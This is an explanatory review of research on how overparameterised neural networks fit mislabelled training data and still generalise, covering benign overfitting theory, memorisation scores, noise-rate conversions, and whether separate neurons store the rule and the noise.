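# Separate subnetworks for generalisation and for memorised noise in neural networks

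## What is the hypothesis, and what would it explain?

A large neural network can fit every example in its training data, including those with wrong labels, and still predict well on new examples. One proposed explanation is that a small part of the network stores the general pattern, while the rest stores errors and one-off cases. If so, a researcher could in principle find the small part and switch off everything else, removing the memorised noise while keeping the general pattern.

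### Networks, training and the puzzle

A network that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its prediction. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write the standard form as a nest of simple steps:

f(x; θ) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ_1(W_1 x) ⋯))

Each matrix W holds the weights of one layer, the adjustable numbers that multiply the previous layer's outputs. Each row belongs to one neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed function σ, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of σ is the neuron's activation.

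Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the scores match the labels, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes a true label from a false one. Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the prediction matches the supplied label. Test accuracy is the same share for examples kept out of training, and in the experiments relevant here the test labels are true.

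Zhang, Bengio and colleagues posed the puzzle in its modern form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network of about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and it scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels without any retuning of the training settings.

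Such networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit their training data exactly, including any false labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is roughly 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in their network. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights did not account for the good test results. The network scored 89.05% on the test set with these measures, only about three points more than without them.

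Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is close to true error when the network can reach only a limited class of functions. The random-label result shows that gradient descent does not restrict networks to such a class in practice. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if the reachable class were small, training error on the random labels would have been high. They find that newer accounts mostly appeal to the simplicity of the particular function that training selects, and that no theorem yet links this kind of simplicity to good prediction.

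For the hypothesis, the experiments between the two extremes matter most. Zhang and colleagues randomised each label with some probability and raised the probability in steps. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time. Test error climbed steadily, but it reached the 90% of pure guessing only when all the labels were random. Their reading was that networks "capture the remaining signal in the data" while fitting the noisy part by brute force. That already describes two things going on in one set of weights. (The noise does have a price. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) found test error rising roughly in line with the noise in image networks trained to a perfect fit, so benign overfitting, where an exact fit does little or no harm, is an ideal that these networks miss.)

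### Three versions of the claim

The statement that a network "has a generalising part" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

- (a) The learned function is a sum of a simple function and a noise-fitting function.
- (b) The rule and the noise lie along different directions in the network's weights or activations.
- (c) The rule and the noise occupy different neurons, or different paths from neuron to neuron through the layers, and the part with the rule is small.

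Bartlett and colleagues write the sum (a) as f̂ = f̂₀ + Δ. Any function can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the split is only meaningful because of the conditions on its two components. The component f̂₀ must be simple and must not fit the noisy data by itself. Adding Δ must make the fit exact while keeping the test error close to that of f̂₀ alone. The existence of such a split is a theorem for certain linear models. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that it also exists for deep networks, but they call the question "wide-open".

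A network's output can be the sum of a part that follows the signal and a part that fits the noise, without its neurons being divided between the two. *Mind the spikes* (2023) gives a clear example, a network whose activation function is a ReLU plus a tiny, rapid wiggle. The ReLU terms of all the neurons add up to a smooth function that follows the signal, while the wiggles add up to the spikes that reach the noisy data points. Every neuron contributes to both sums, so removing a neuron takes away some of each.

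A direction in the activations (b) is a weighted combination of neurons, such as twice the third minus half the eighth. The rule could lie in a combination to which every neuron contributes a little. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found something like this in two-layer networks that they trained on addition modulo 113 (where only the remainder after division by 113 counts). In a network trained with 80% false answers, they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, and the filtered network answered nearly all test questions correctly. Keeping selected whole neurons helped far less. They point out that the filtered network and the leftover network do not add up to the original, because the ReLU is not linear. So separating directions successfully does not produce the sum (a), at least not exactly.

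Claim (c), about neurons, is the strongest, and evidence for a sum or for separable directions does not establish it. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, state it most plainly. They attribute grokking, the delayed jump from fitting the training data to generalising, to competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that takes over. Their training data had no false labels, however, so the dense subnetwork was fitting true answers without using the rule. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, did use false labels, in modular addition, and proposed that neurons with strongly periodic weights generalise while the others memorise. Their hypothesis does not require the generalising group to be small, and a claim that it is small would need its own evidence.

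The rival view, entanglement, is that the same neurons both generalise and memorise. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports small models that memorised noisy labels using their existing mechanisms for generalising, with only slight shifts in the activation patterns of neurons already in use. If memorisation usually works this way, there may be no separate memorising subnetwork to remove.

To test the claim about neurons, researchers run subnetworks. A subnetwork is a chosen subset of a network's neurons or weights, run with the others set to zero. Ablation means switching neurons or weights off to see which behaviour disappears. Pruning means removing them permanently, usually starting with those that score lowest on some measure of importance. Merrill and colleagues, for example, ranked neurons by the size of their incoming weights and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that reproduced every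 prediction of the full network on a given set of inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions (plus a constant), so dividing the neurons also divides the function. Deeper networks can't be divided this simply, because later layers mix the outputs of earlier ones.

The idea of a small generalising subnetwork is attractive because classical learning theory would cover it. The guarantee that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe holds for every function in a limited class, so it holds for whichever one training selects. A subnetwork of twenty neurons is itself a twenty-neuron network. Given enough examples, its accuracy on the training labels must, with high probability, be close to its accuracy on fresh labels from the same source, however many other neurons surround it. This would still not explain why gradient descent produces such a subnetwork,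 or why the rest of the network, which memorises noise and also feeds the output, does so little harm to accuracy on new inputs.

### What counts as memorised

Memorisation is easy to define and count when an experimenter plants the false labels. It means fitting labels that the general pattern does not predict, and the experimenter knows which labels those are, whereas ordinary datasets do not identify them.

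Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offered a definition that needs none. Take a training procedure, a dataset S and one labelled example (x, y) in it. Its memorisation score is

Pr[h(x) = y, training on S] − Pr[h(x) = y, training on S without (x, y)]

where h is the trained network and the probability runs over the randomness of training. If 90% of networks give a photograph its label when it is in the training set, and 20% do when it is missing, its score is 0.7. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised above some fixed value such as 0.5. He also shows that the average score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy.

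Computing this directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared, for each example, the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang found that the high-scoring examples were a mixture of mislabelled pictures and correctly labelled but unusual ones.

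That mixture is a difficulty for the hypothesis, and Feldman's theory explains why it arises. A class such as "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as species, poses and kinds of background. Some are so rare that a dataset of n examples contains only one representative. Memorising that example helps if the subpopulation makes up around 1/n of all cases, because similar ones will appear later, but it doesn't help if the example is an outlier or a labelling error. The training procedure cannot distinguish these cases from one example. In a worked case with 50,000 samples from a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples appear only once, and a learner that fails to fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy.

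Feldman and Zhang found the effect in practice. Removing the 32% of ImageNet training images with high memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. They also identified 1,462 test images whose correct classification depended noticeably on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of these, it depended on just one training image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features.

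If an ordinary image classifier has a memorising component, that component would store a good deal of correct information about rare cases. Removing it would lower test accuracy even if the separation were perfect, so a drop in accuracy would not by itself refute the hypothesis. Modular arithmetic avoids this problem because every correct answer follows from one rule, which leaves no unusual but correct cases to memorise.

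The leave-one-out score is also limited here because it describes a training procedure and a dataset, averaged over many networks, and does not show where memorisation occurs inside any one of them. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven definitions of memorisation and finds none in general use. Planted false labels are more useful for locating memorisation inside a network, provided the experimenter has counted them correctly.

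### Noise rates and the score to look for

The number of mislabelled examples depends on which of two meanings "60% label noise" has. Some experimenters, including Liu and Lu, pick 60% of the training examples and give each a label drawn only from the wrong classes. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, draw the new labels from all the classes, so some examples keep their correct label by chance. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) calls the first method "symm-exc", because the draw excludes the true label, and the second "symm-inc", because it includes it.

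If an experimenter redraws a fraction p of the labels at random from K classes, a fraction p/K of all labels will be redrawn correctly by chance, so the noise rate is p − p/K. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) gives the conversion for ten classes, where redrawing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the labels makes 18%, 36%, 54%, 72% and 90% of them false. With two classes, the noise rate is half the redrawn fraction. For addition modulo 97, which has 97 possible answers, the two are almost the same, and redrawing 35% of the labels makes 34.6% false.

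The correction matters because the hypothesis predicts a number. Let a be the noise rate. A component that holds the rule and nothing else gives the true answer on every training example. It therefore agrees with all the true labels and none of the false ones, and its training accuracy is exactly 1 − a. For ten classes with 60% of the labels redrawn, the ideal scores are:

| | All training labels | True training labels | False training labels | Test set |
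|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component with only the rule | 46% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Component that guesses at random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A reader who took 60% as the noise rate would expect 40% in the first column and might wrongly attribute the other six points to leftover memorisation. The column for false labels is the most informative, because a component that ablation has merely broken scores at chance there, while the rule alone scores below chance. Real image classifiers make errors, which change these figures somewhat. A component that is right 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other classes, would score about 42% on all the training labels and about 1% on the false ones.

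Whole networks can show this signature. Doshi and colleagues corrupted 35% of the answers in modular addition and trained networks with a strong enough penalty on large weights. Training accuracy settled near 65% while test accuracy was 100%. The networks gave the true answers on the corrupted examples, so they no longer held the noise. The hypothesis requires part of a network to get the same scores while the full network still returns every false label. It also requires the neurons outside that part to fit the false labels and fail on the test set.

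## Why can a model fit false labels exactly and still predict well?

A model can fit false labels and still predict well if it stores the errors in features that hardly affect its predictions on new examples. This is the main idea in the theory of benign overfitting. It is easiest to see in linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its input features. In this setting, "label noise" means a random error added to each training label.

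When a linear regression has more features than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit every label exactly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the exact fit with the smallest norm, or sum of squared weights. Gradient descent started from zero reaches this fit because each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, and no other exact fit is such a combination.

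### A worked example

Take n = 100 training examples. Each has one signal feature s with variance 1, and k = 10,000 weak features z with variance v = 0.0001 each, all independent and averaging zero. The true rule is y = s, and each training label also contains a random error ε with variance 0.25, so a typical error is about 0.5. The model has one weight w for the signal and a list of weights u for the weak features. It must satisfy

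w s_i + u·z_i = s_i + ε_i for every example i,

while keeping w² + ‖u‖² as small as possible.

Suppose first that w is already chosen. The weak features then have to supply whatever is left over, r_i = s_i + ε_i − w s_i. If Z is the table of weak features, with one row per example, the smallest u that does this is Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹r. Each entry of ZZᵀ compares two training examples by multiplying their weak features together and adding up the products. An example compared with itself gives a sum of 10,000 squares that average 0.0001, which is close to kv = 1. For two different examples the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the sum is only about v√k = 0.01. So ZZᵀ is close to kv times the identity matrix, and

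u ≈ Σ r_i z_i / (kv), with ‖u‖² ≈ Σ r_i² / (kv).

The weights on the weak features are therefore a sum of the training examples' weak features, each scaled by the error the weights must store for that example.

That leaves the choice of w, which has to minimise w² + Σ(s_i + ε_i − w s_i)²/(kv). Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ s_i(s_i + ε_i) / (Σ s_i² + kv) ≈ n/(n + kv) + Σ s_i ε_i/(n + kv).

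The first term is 100/101, or about 0.99, so the model recovers nearly all of the rule. The second term is a random error with a variance of about n × 0.25/(n + kv)², or roughly 0.0025.

The weak features supply exactly r_i on training example i, because z_i matches its own copy inside u. A new example has no copy in u, so its weak features overlap with the stored ones only by chance, and their contribution has variance v‖u‖². Since Σ r_i² is about n × 0.25 = 25, this variance is about n × 0.25/k = 0.0025. Stored errors of around 0.5 on the training examples therefore shift the prediction on a new example with a standard deviation of only around 0.05.

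The disturbance from the weak features and the random error in w each add 0.0025 to the expected squared error, and the slight shrinking of w adds 0.0001, for a total of about 0.005. No rule can predict the noise in new labels, which has variance 0.25, so the expected squared error is at least 0.25. Fitting all 100 noisy labels exactly raises it to about 0.255.

The general theorem has the same two noise terms. Bartlett, Long and colleagues order the independent directions in the input by their variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and set aside the k* strongest, just enough that the remaining total variance is large compared with n times the biggest remaining one. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then costs

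σ²(k*/n + n/R), where R = (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i² over the remaining directions.

R is the effective number of weak directions across which the fitted noise is spread. In the example, k* is 1 and R is 10,000, so each term is 0.01 and the added error is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, as before.

This can easily fail when the numbers change. If only 200 weak features shared the same total variance, the stored errors would add about 0.25 at a new point, as much as the label noise. If the weak features were stronger, with v = 0.01, the total kv would be 100 and the signal weight would drop to 100/200 = 0.5, because storing the signal example by example would take the same weight norm as learning it. Benign overfitting needs many weak directions whose total variance is small compared with n. For infinite-dimensional inputs with a fixed distribution, Bartlett, Long and colleagues found that it occurs only if the variances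 decay at a rate within a very narrow range. The range is much wider when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

### The simple part and the spiky part

The fitted function here splits into a simple part f̂₀ and a correction Δ, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe. The simple part, ws, is close to the true rule and does not fit the noisy labels. The correction, u·z, is spiky, meaning that it jumps to the value needed to fit the label at each training point and is close to zero almost everywhere else.

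In this example, deleting the 10,000 weak features would leave the rule as a separate generalising component, but only because of the choice of coordinates. Suppose we rotate the input space at random, so that each of the 10,001 new features mixes all the old ones. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so the smallest exact fit makes the same predictions as before. Each new weight now contains about 0.01 from the rule and about 0.05 from the stored errors. The function still splits into f̂₀ and Δ, and the rule still lies along one direction, but no subset of the weights holds the rule alone.

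### Signal and noise in the same neuron

A linear model has no neurons, so studying one can't show whether neurons specialise. Very wide networks behave almost like linear functions of their weights during training, but Bartlett, Long and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes independent components, which the network's features don't have. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) analysed a network directly, tracking how much signal and noise each neuron picks up during training. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the method to the ordinary ReLU and to false labels.

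In their model, each input consists of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch is the signal, a fixed vector μ if the true label is +1 and −μ if it is −1. The other patch, ξ, is random noise with variance σ² in each entry, unrelated to the label. A fraction a of the training labels is flipped. The network has m neurons that push the output towards +1 and m that push it towards −1, and each neuron processes both patches. The output is the average activation of the first group minus that of the second.

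The gradient from one training example is a combination of that example's two patches. Training can therefore only ever add multiples of μ and of the noise vectors ξ_i to a neuron's weights. At any moment the weights of neuron r in group j (where j is +1 or −1) are

w = starting weights + j γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖².

The signal coefficient γ roughly measures how strongly the neuron has learned to respond to its own class's signal. The noise coefficient ρ_i roughly measures its learned response to the noise in training example i. With 1,000 training examples, each neuron has one signal coefficient and 1,000 noise coefficients.

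To fit a flipped label, the network must increase that example's noise coefficients until they outweigh the signal. Flipped labels also push the signal coefficient γ in the wrong direction, and researchers have looked for this conflict between gradients in real image classifiers too. Kou and colleagues prove that γ grows anyway, because the training examples affect the weights by amounts that stay within a constant factor of each other, and more of the labels are true than false. The proof requires the noise rate to be below some small constant, so it doesn't cover heavily corrupted datasets.

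A rough calculation gives the condition for benign overfitting. After training, each neuron's positive noise coefficients add up to something of order n, and its signal coefficient is about that sum times ‖μ‖²/(σ²d). The response to the signal in a new input is therefore of order n‖μ‖²/(σ²d). The noise in the new input overlaps with each stored noise vector by about 1/√d, with a random sign, so n of these overlaps add up to about √(n/d). The signal dominates when the first quantity exceeds the second, and squaring both gives

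n‖μ‖⁴ > σ⁴d.

Kou and colleagues prove that this is the dividing line, up to constant factors. Well above the line, test error is at most a + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)) for some constant C. Test labels are flipped at the same rate as training labels, so a is the lowest possible error. Well below the line, test error is at least a + 0.1. The network fits all its training labels in both cases, so you can't tell from a perfect fit alone whether the overfitting is harmful. In one of their simulations, with 20 training examples, 10% flipped labels, d = 100 and a signal of length 5, test error settled at the 10% minimum while training loss went to zero.

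The proof also counts against the idea of a separate generalising subnetwork. Throughout training, the ratio of the signal coefficient to the summed noise coefficients is the same for all neurons, up to constant factors, so every neuron both learns the rule and stores noise. Subtracting the noise terms from each neuron's weights would leave a network that follows the rule, so the theory supports separable directions in the weights. Removing whole neurons would not have this effect. Deleting a random half of each group from a wide network would leave about half of the signal and half of the noise stored for each example, so the smaller network should still return most of the false labels.

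The even spread is partly due to the ReLU, under which all active neurons learn at the same speed. The 2022 analysis instead raised the ReLU to a power above two. Neurons that start with a larger response then learn faster, and a few can dominate. The neuron that leads for the signal need not be the one that leads for a particular noise vector, so more specialisation seems possible in that setting. Both analyses cover only two-layer networks and a rule that consists of a single direction. They show that benign overfitting doesn't need separate neurons for signal and noise, but not that real networks lack them.

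### When the stored noise is useful

The noise patch in this model has the same distribution for both classes. In photographs, though, the details that vary from image to image also differ by class. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, gave each class k its own matrix A_k, which makes the noise in that class vary mostly in directions typical of the class. All their labels are true, and "noise" here means only the part of the input outside the class's fixed signal.

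They found a second way for overfitting to be benign. Stored noise from one bird photograph may overlap with the details of another bird photograph more than with those of a truck. If so, the noise coefficients push new images towards the right class. For unusual examples of class k, the test error is small when the ratio

n_k‖A_kᵀA_k‖² / (n_j‖A_kᵀA_j‖²)

is large for every other class j, where n_k and n_j are the numbers of training examples. The numerator measures how much the noise overlaps within the class, and the denominator how much it overlaps with another class. The formula also implies that adding training examples of other classes can reduce accuracy on a class's unusual members.

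In simulations with five classes, Xu and Chen obtained nearly perfect test accuracy with almost no signal when this ratio was high. For real images, they scored each training picture by how much it increased the overlap within its class, a score that can be computed without any training. Removing high-scoring pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 reduced test accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones. The high-scoring pictures were scrawled digits and hard-to-recognise objects. This fits Feldman's argument that memorising rare cases helps, and in this model the noise coefficients store that useful knowledge.

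### Rules and facts in one model

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) requires a model to both learn a rule and memorise random labels, whereas most of this theory treats memorisation as something to be tolerated. Inputs are random vectors with d entries. With probability 1 − ε, a training example gets its label from the rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the entries. With probability ε, it is a "fact", whose label is +1 or −1 at random. The learner isn't told which examples are which. Because a random label matches the rule half the time, the training data are the same as data with a noise rate of ε/2. The setup differs from ordinary label noise in its scoring, which counts errors on the facts as well as errors in applying the rule to new inputs.

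A linear classifier cannot do well at both. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets only half of the facts right, and any change that improves its recall moves it away from the rule. A wide network with a fixed random first layer and trained output weights can do better, because its activation function has a linear and a nonlinear part. Farné and colleagues show that, in the limit of large d and infinite width, only the strengths of these parts matter. Call them b for the linear part and c for the nonlinear part. A similarity function that represents all such networks is

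K(q) = b²q + c²q²,

where q is the normalised overlap of two inputs. Two different inputs have an overlap of only about 1/√d, so the second term nearly vanishes between them. An input compared with itself has q = 1, and the second term is then c². The nonlinear part therefore gives each training example a storage place that it barely shares with any other, which is what the 10,000 weak features did in the linear example. The quantity c² has the same role as kv.

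When training minimises squared error, there is a best balance between the two parts:

c²/b² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The ratio is about 0.94 with 10% facts and about 5.3 with 50% facts. A model with exactly this ratio recalls all the facts, and its error on new inputs is as low as any model of this type can reach, even one tuned for the rule alone. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, that error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. The gap grows with more data, because the best possible learner halves its error when the data double, while these models need about four times as much data to halve theirs.

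Farné and colleagues also tested trained networks on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training pictures. They trained each network, froze everything except the output weights, and refitted those with penalties of increasing strength. In a two-layer network, the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs left some of the car labels wrong. In a four-layer network, the best penalty left them all right. This is good evidence that rule and facts can coexist in learned features. It is a mild test of false labels, though, because all the random labels belonged to cars, which look quite different from cats and dogs. To fit a false label on a cat, a network has to override the rule for cats. The refitted output weights also used all the features at once, and Farné and colleagues leave open whether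 memorisation is concentrated in particular parts of a network.

### Why noise takes more room than a rule

All of these models have far more room for noise than for the rule, with 10,000 weak features to one signal feature, or n noise coefficients to one signal coefficient. Counting bits shows why some imbalance of this kind is unavoidable.

Take addition modulo 113, the task in several of the arithmetic experiments. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and half of them make a training set of about 6,384. Suppose 30% of the answers, about 1,915, are false, each drawn at random from the 112 wrong answers. Specifying one false answer takes log₂(112) ≈ 6.8 bits, so all of them take about 13,000 bits. The network must also distinguish the false examples from the true ones. Marking 30% of a list at random costs

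−0.3 log₂(0.3) − 0.7 log₂(0.7) ≈ 0.88 bits per example,

or about 5,600 bits in all. The total is roughly 18,600 bits, and no clever encoding can reduce it much, because random choices have no pattern to exploit. The rule fits in one line. Without the rule, a table of all 6,384 training answers would take about 43,500 bits. Learning the rule thus saves more than half of the storage, and nearly everything that remains is noise.

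Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the same count in general form. They measure how much a network's predictions reveal about the supplied labels beyond what the true labels already reveal. For N equally common classes and a noise rate a, with false labels drawn evenly from the wrong classes, a network that has memorised everything reaches

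h(a) + a log₂(N − 1) bits per example,

where h(a) is the cost of marking which labels are false. Putting in N = 113 and a = 0.3 gives 2.92 bits, and 6,384 examples then need about 18,700 bits, which matches the sum above up to rounding.

Their experiments used MNIST and a network with 669,706 weights. At a noise rate of 40%, memorising all 60,000 training labels would take about 134,000 bits, or 0.2 bits per weight, which is well within the network's capacity. The measured quantity rose during training as the network fitted more false labels. On held-out images with freshly drawn false labels it stayed near zero, as expected if the network had stored individual labels and learned nothing from them that applies to new ones. How experimenters make noise matters, because a label that is never the true one still contains a little information about the truth. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced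 every label with a wrong one, the network learned to avoid the right answer, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

Learning rules can also take up a substantial part of a model's capacity. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes a task in which a model stores individual facts and also learns rules for combining them. It reports that increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 made models of a fixed size accept more false facts, and that the effect was smaller in larger models. The rule for modular addition is short, but that description fits photograph recognition much less well.

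A short rule can still be spread over many neurons. In the model of Kou and colleagues, the rule is a single vector μ, and all 2m neurons carry a share of it. The bit count is also a poor guide to the number of memorising neurons. For modular addition, a neuron might have 226 incoming weights, one for each possible value of each of the two input numbers, and 113 outgoing weights. At 16 bits per weight, it could hold at most about 5,400 bits. Four such neurons could in principle hold all the noise, though nothing suggests that gradient descent packs information anywhere near that tightly.

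A small generalising subnetwork would need something in training to concentrate the rule in a few neurons. In the linear case, keeping the sum of squared weights small does not do this, because the sum is the same however the rule is spread over the coordinates. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values does favour few non-zero weights. But *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that, for exact fits chosen this way, whether overfitting is benign can depend heavily on whether the data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

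## Do clean and corrupted examples use different paths through a network?

Training may fit different examples with different neurons in a ReLU network, because an example doesn't change the incoming weights of a neuron that outputs zero for it. Theunissen, Davel and Barnard built on this fact in a 2019 paper, which they extended in *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning* (2020). They call the examples that activate a neuron its sample set. They argue that clean and corrupted examples tend to fall into different sample sets, so training fits them with different neurons, and the neurons that fitted the noise then have little effect on new, clean examples.

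### How an example changes a weight

Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, derive the update for a single weight. Take the weight from neuron k to neuron j in the next layer. An example affects this weight only if it activates both neurons. Its effect also depends on the active paths from j, which are the chains of active neurons that lead from j to an output. The full update is

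Δw = η Σ_{s∈S} a_k(s) Σ_{p∈P(s)} (product of the weights along p) × (y_p(s) − z_p(s)).

Here S is the set of examples that activate both neurons, a_k(s) is the activation of k for example s, and P(s) is the set of active paths from j. At the output where path p ends, y is the target value and z is the network's current value. The constant η is the step size.

Suppose a picture of a 3 gives neuron k an activation of 2. One active path leads from j to the output for "3", and the weights along it multiply to 0.5. If that output is 0.4 and should be 1, the error is 0.6, and the picture contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 to the sum. A picture of a 7 that leaves j inactive contributes nothing, however badly the network misclassifies it, so 3s and 7s can train different weights.

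A second picture of a 3, almost identical to the first, is falsely labelled 8. It activates the same neurons, but its target at the "3" output is 0, so it contributes 2 × 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.4. The two pictures push the same weight in opposite directions. They can train different neurons only if some earlier layer turns the slight difference between them into different activation patterns.

Two examples can also have almost no complete path in common and still share many neurons and weights. Suppose two unrelated examples each activate a random half of the neurons in each of ten hidden layers. The second example then shares only one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the first example's active paths, but it shares half of the first example's active neurons and a quarter of the weights between them.

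Davel and colleagues found that neurons specialise by class in networks trained on clean data. Neurons in the first few layers responded to some examples from several classes, while each neuron deeper in the network responded to nearly all of a class or nearly none of it. In the first two layers, almost every test image had its own on/off pattern, whereas the last layers had close to one pattern per class. This doesn't show whether neurons also separate a class's clean examples from its corrupted ones.

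### Three kinds of noise

Theunissen and colleagues trained 297 fully connected ReLU networks, each with ten hidden layers of 512 neurons and about 2.8 million weights. They used MNIST and two datasets of the same size and format, FMNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Each network was trained on 55,000 images without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or other explicit regularisation. All but four networks fitted their training data perfectly, and those four came very close.

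Each network's training data contained one kind of corruption, applied to each image with probability p:

- False labels, drawn only from the wrong classes, so that p is also the noise rate.
- Gaussian inputs, where random static with the same mean and spread replaced the image and the label stayed the same.
- Structured inputs, where the image was turned by 90 degrees and its brightness inverted, again with the label unchanged.

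Test error on clean images rose roughly in proportion to the share of false labels. Both kinds of input corruption had almost no effect until too few clean images remained to learn from.

Theunissen and colleagues considered two explanations. The networks might memorise individual examples and classify a new image by its resemblance to them, or they might use general rules in some regions of the learned function and ad hoc fixes for the corrupted examples in others. The test errors fit both explanations. A program that copied the label of the most similar training image would make about p extra errors with false labels, and it would hardly ever match a real digit to static. Theunissen and colleagues looked at the sample sets to decide between the explanations.

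### Polarisation and its baseline

For each neuron and each class, they computed

polarisation = 2 |1/2 − corrupted share|,

where the corrupted share is the fraction of corrupted examples among those of the class that activate the neuron. If 80 out of 100 are corrupted, the polarisation is 2 × |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.6. It is also 0.6 if 20 out of 100 are corrupted. A value of 1 means that the set is all clean or all corrupted, and 0 means an even mixture. They then averaged over the classes and the neurons in each layer.

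Theunissen and colleagues report that sample sets tended to favour either clean or corrupted examples strongly, and that this polarisation was highest for Gaussian inputs. Structured inputs separated from clean ones early in the network. With false labels, polarisation was lower in the early layers, which separated clean from corrupted examples least well when half of the labels were false. The researchers concluded that some parts of the network are dedicated to clean examples and others to corrupted ones.

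The trouble is that a neuron can score highly without distinguishing between the groups at all. If a fraction p of the examples is corrupted, a neuron that is indifferent to corruption has a corrupted share of about p, and so a polarisation of |1 − 2p|:

| Corruption rate p | Polarisation of an indifferent neuron |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 |

The formula doesn't correct for this, and Theunissen and colleagues don't discuss it. A high average is evidence of separation only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline. The baseline is lowest at 50% false labels, so the low polarisation in early layers at that level is also what we should expect if those layers don't separate the groups at any noise rate.

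A single neuron's score can even fall below the baseline when corrupted examples are overrepresented in its sample set. At p = 0.1, the baseline is 0.8, but a neuron whose set is 30% corrupted scores 0.4, although corrupted examples are three times as common in its set as in the data. It would be more informative to compare the fraction of corrupted examples that activate the neuron with the fraction of clean examples that do.

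Small sample sets also inflate the score. At p = 0.5, an indifferent neuron that responds to four examples of a class has an expected polarisation of 0.375 by chance alone. With 100 examples, this falls to about 0.08. Noise may itself make sample sets smaller, because neurons may fire less often. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) found this effect in networks trained with label noise, but the experimenters redrew the noise at every training step, whereas the false labels here stayed fixed.

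Comparisons at the same corruption rate are more reliable because they share a baseline. The higher polarisation for Gaussian inputs than for false labels is therefore good evidence that networks separate Gaussian noise from digits more than they separate examples with false labels from those with true ones. The increase with depth for false labels is probably real too, but it may be a by-product of fitting them. If one image of a 3 is labelled 3 and another is labelled 8, a network that fits both must respond to them differently by the output layer.

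### Why false labels are harder to explain

The account works well for Gaussian inputs, because a new digit looks nothing like static and may leave the neurons that fitted the static mostly inactive. It works less well for false labels, because a new picture of a 3 looks like both the correctly labelled 3s and the falsely labelled ones. Theunissen and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusions, where they maintain that the network processes true and false labels separately in training, but "with all sub-components triggered" when it classifies test images. If so, the neurons that hold the noise are active on new images, and something other than their separateness must explain why the network still usually classifies those images correctly.

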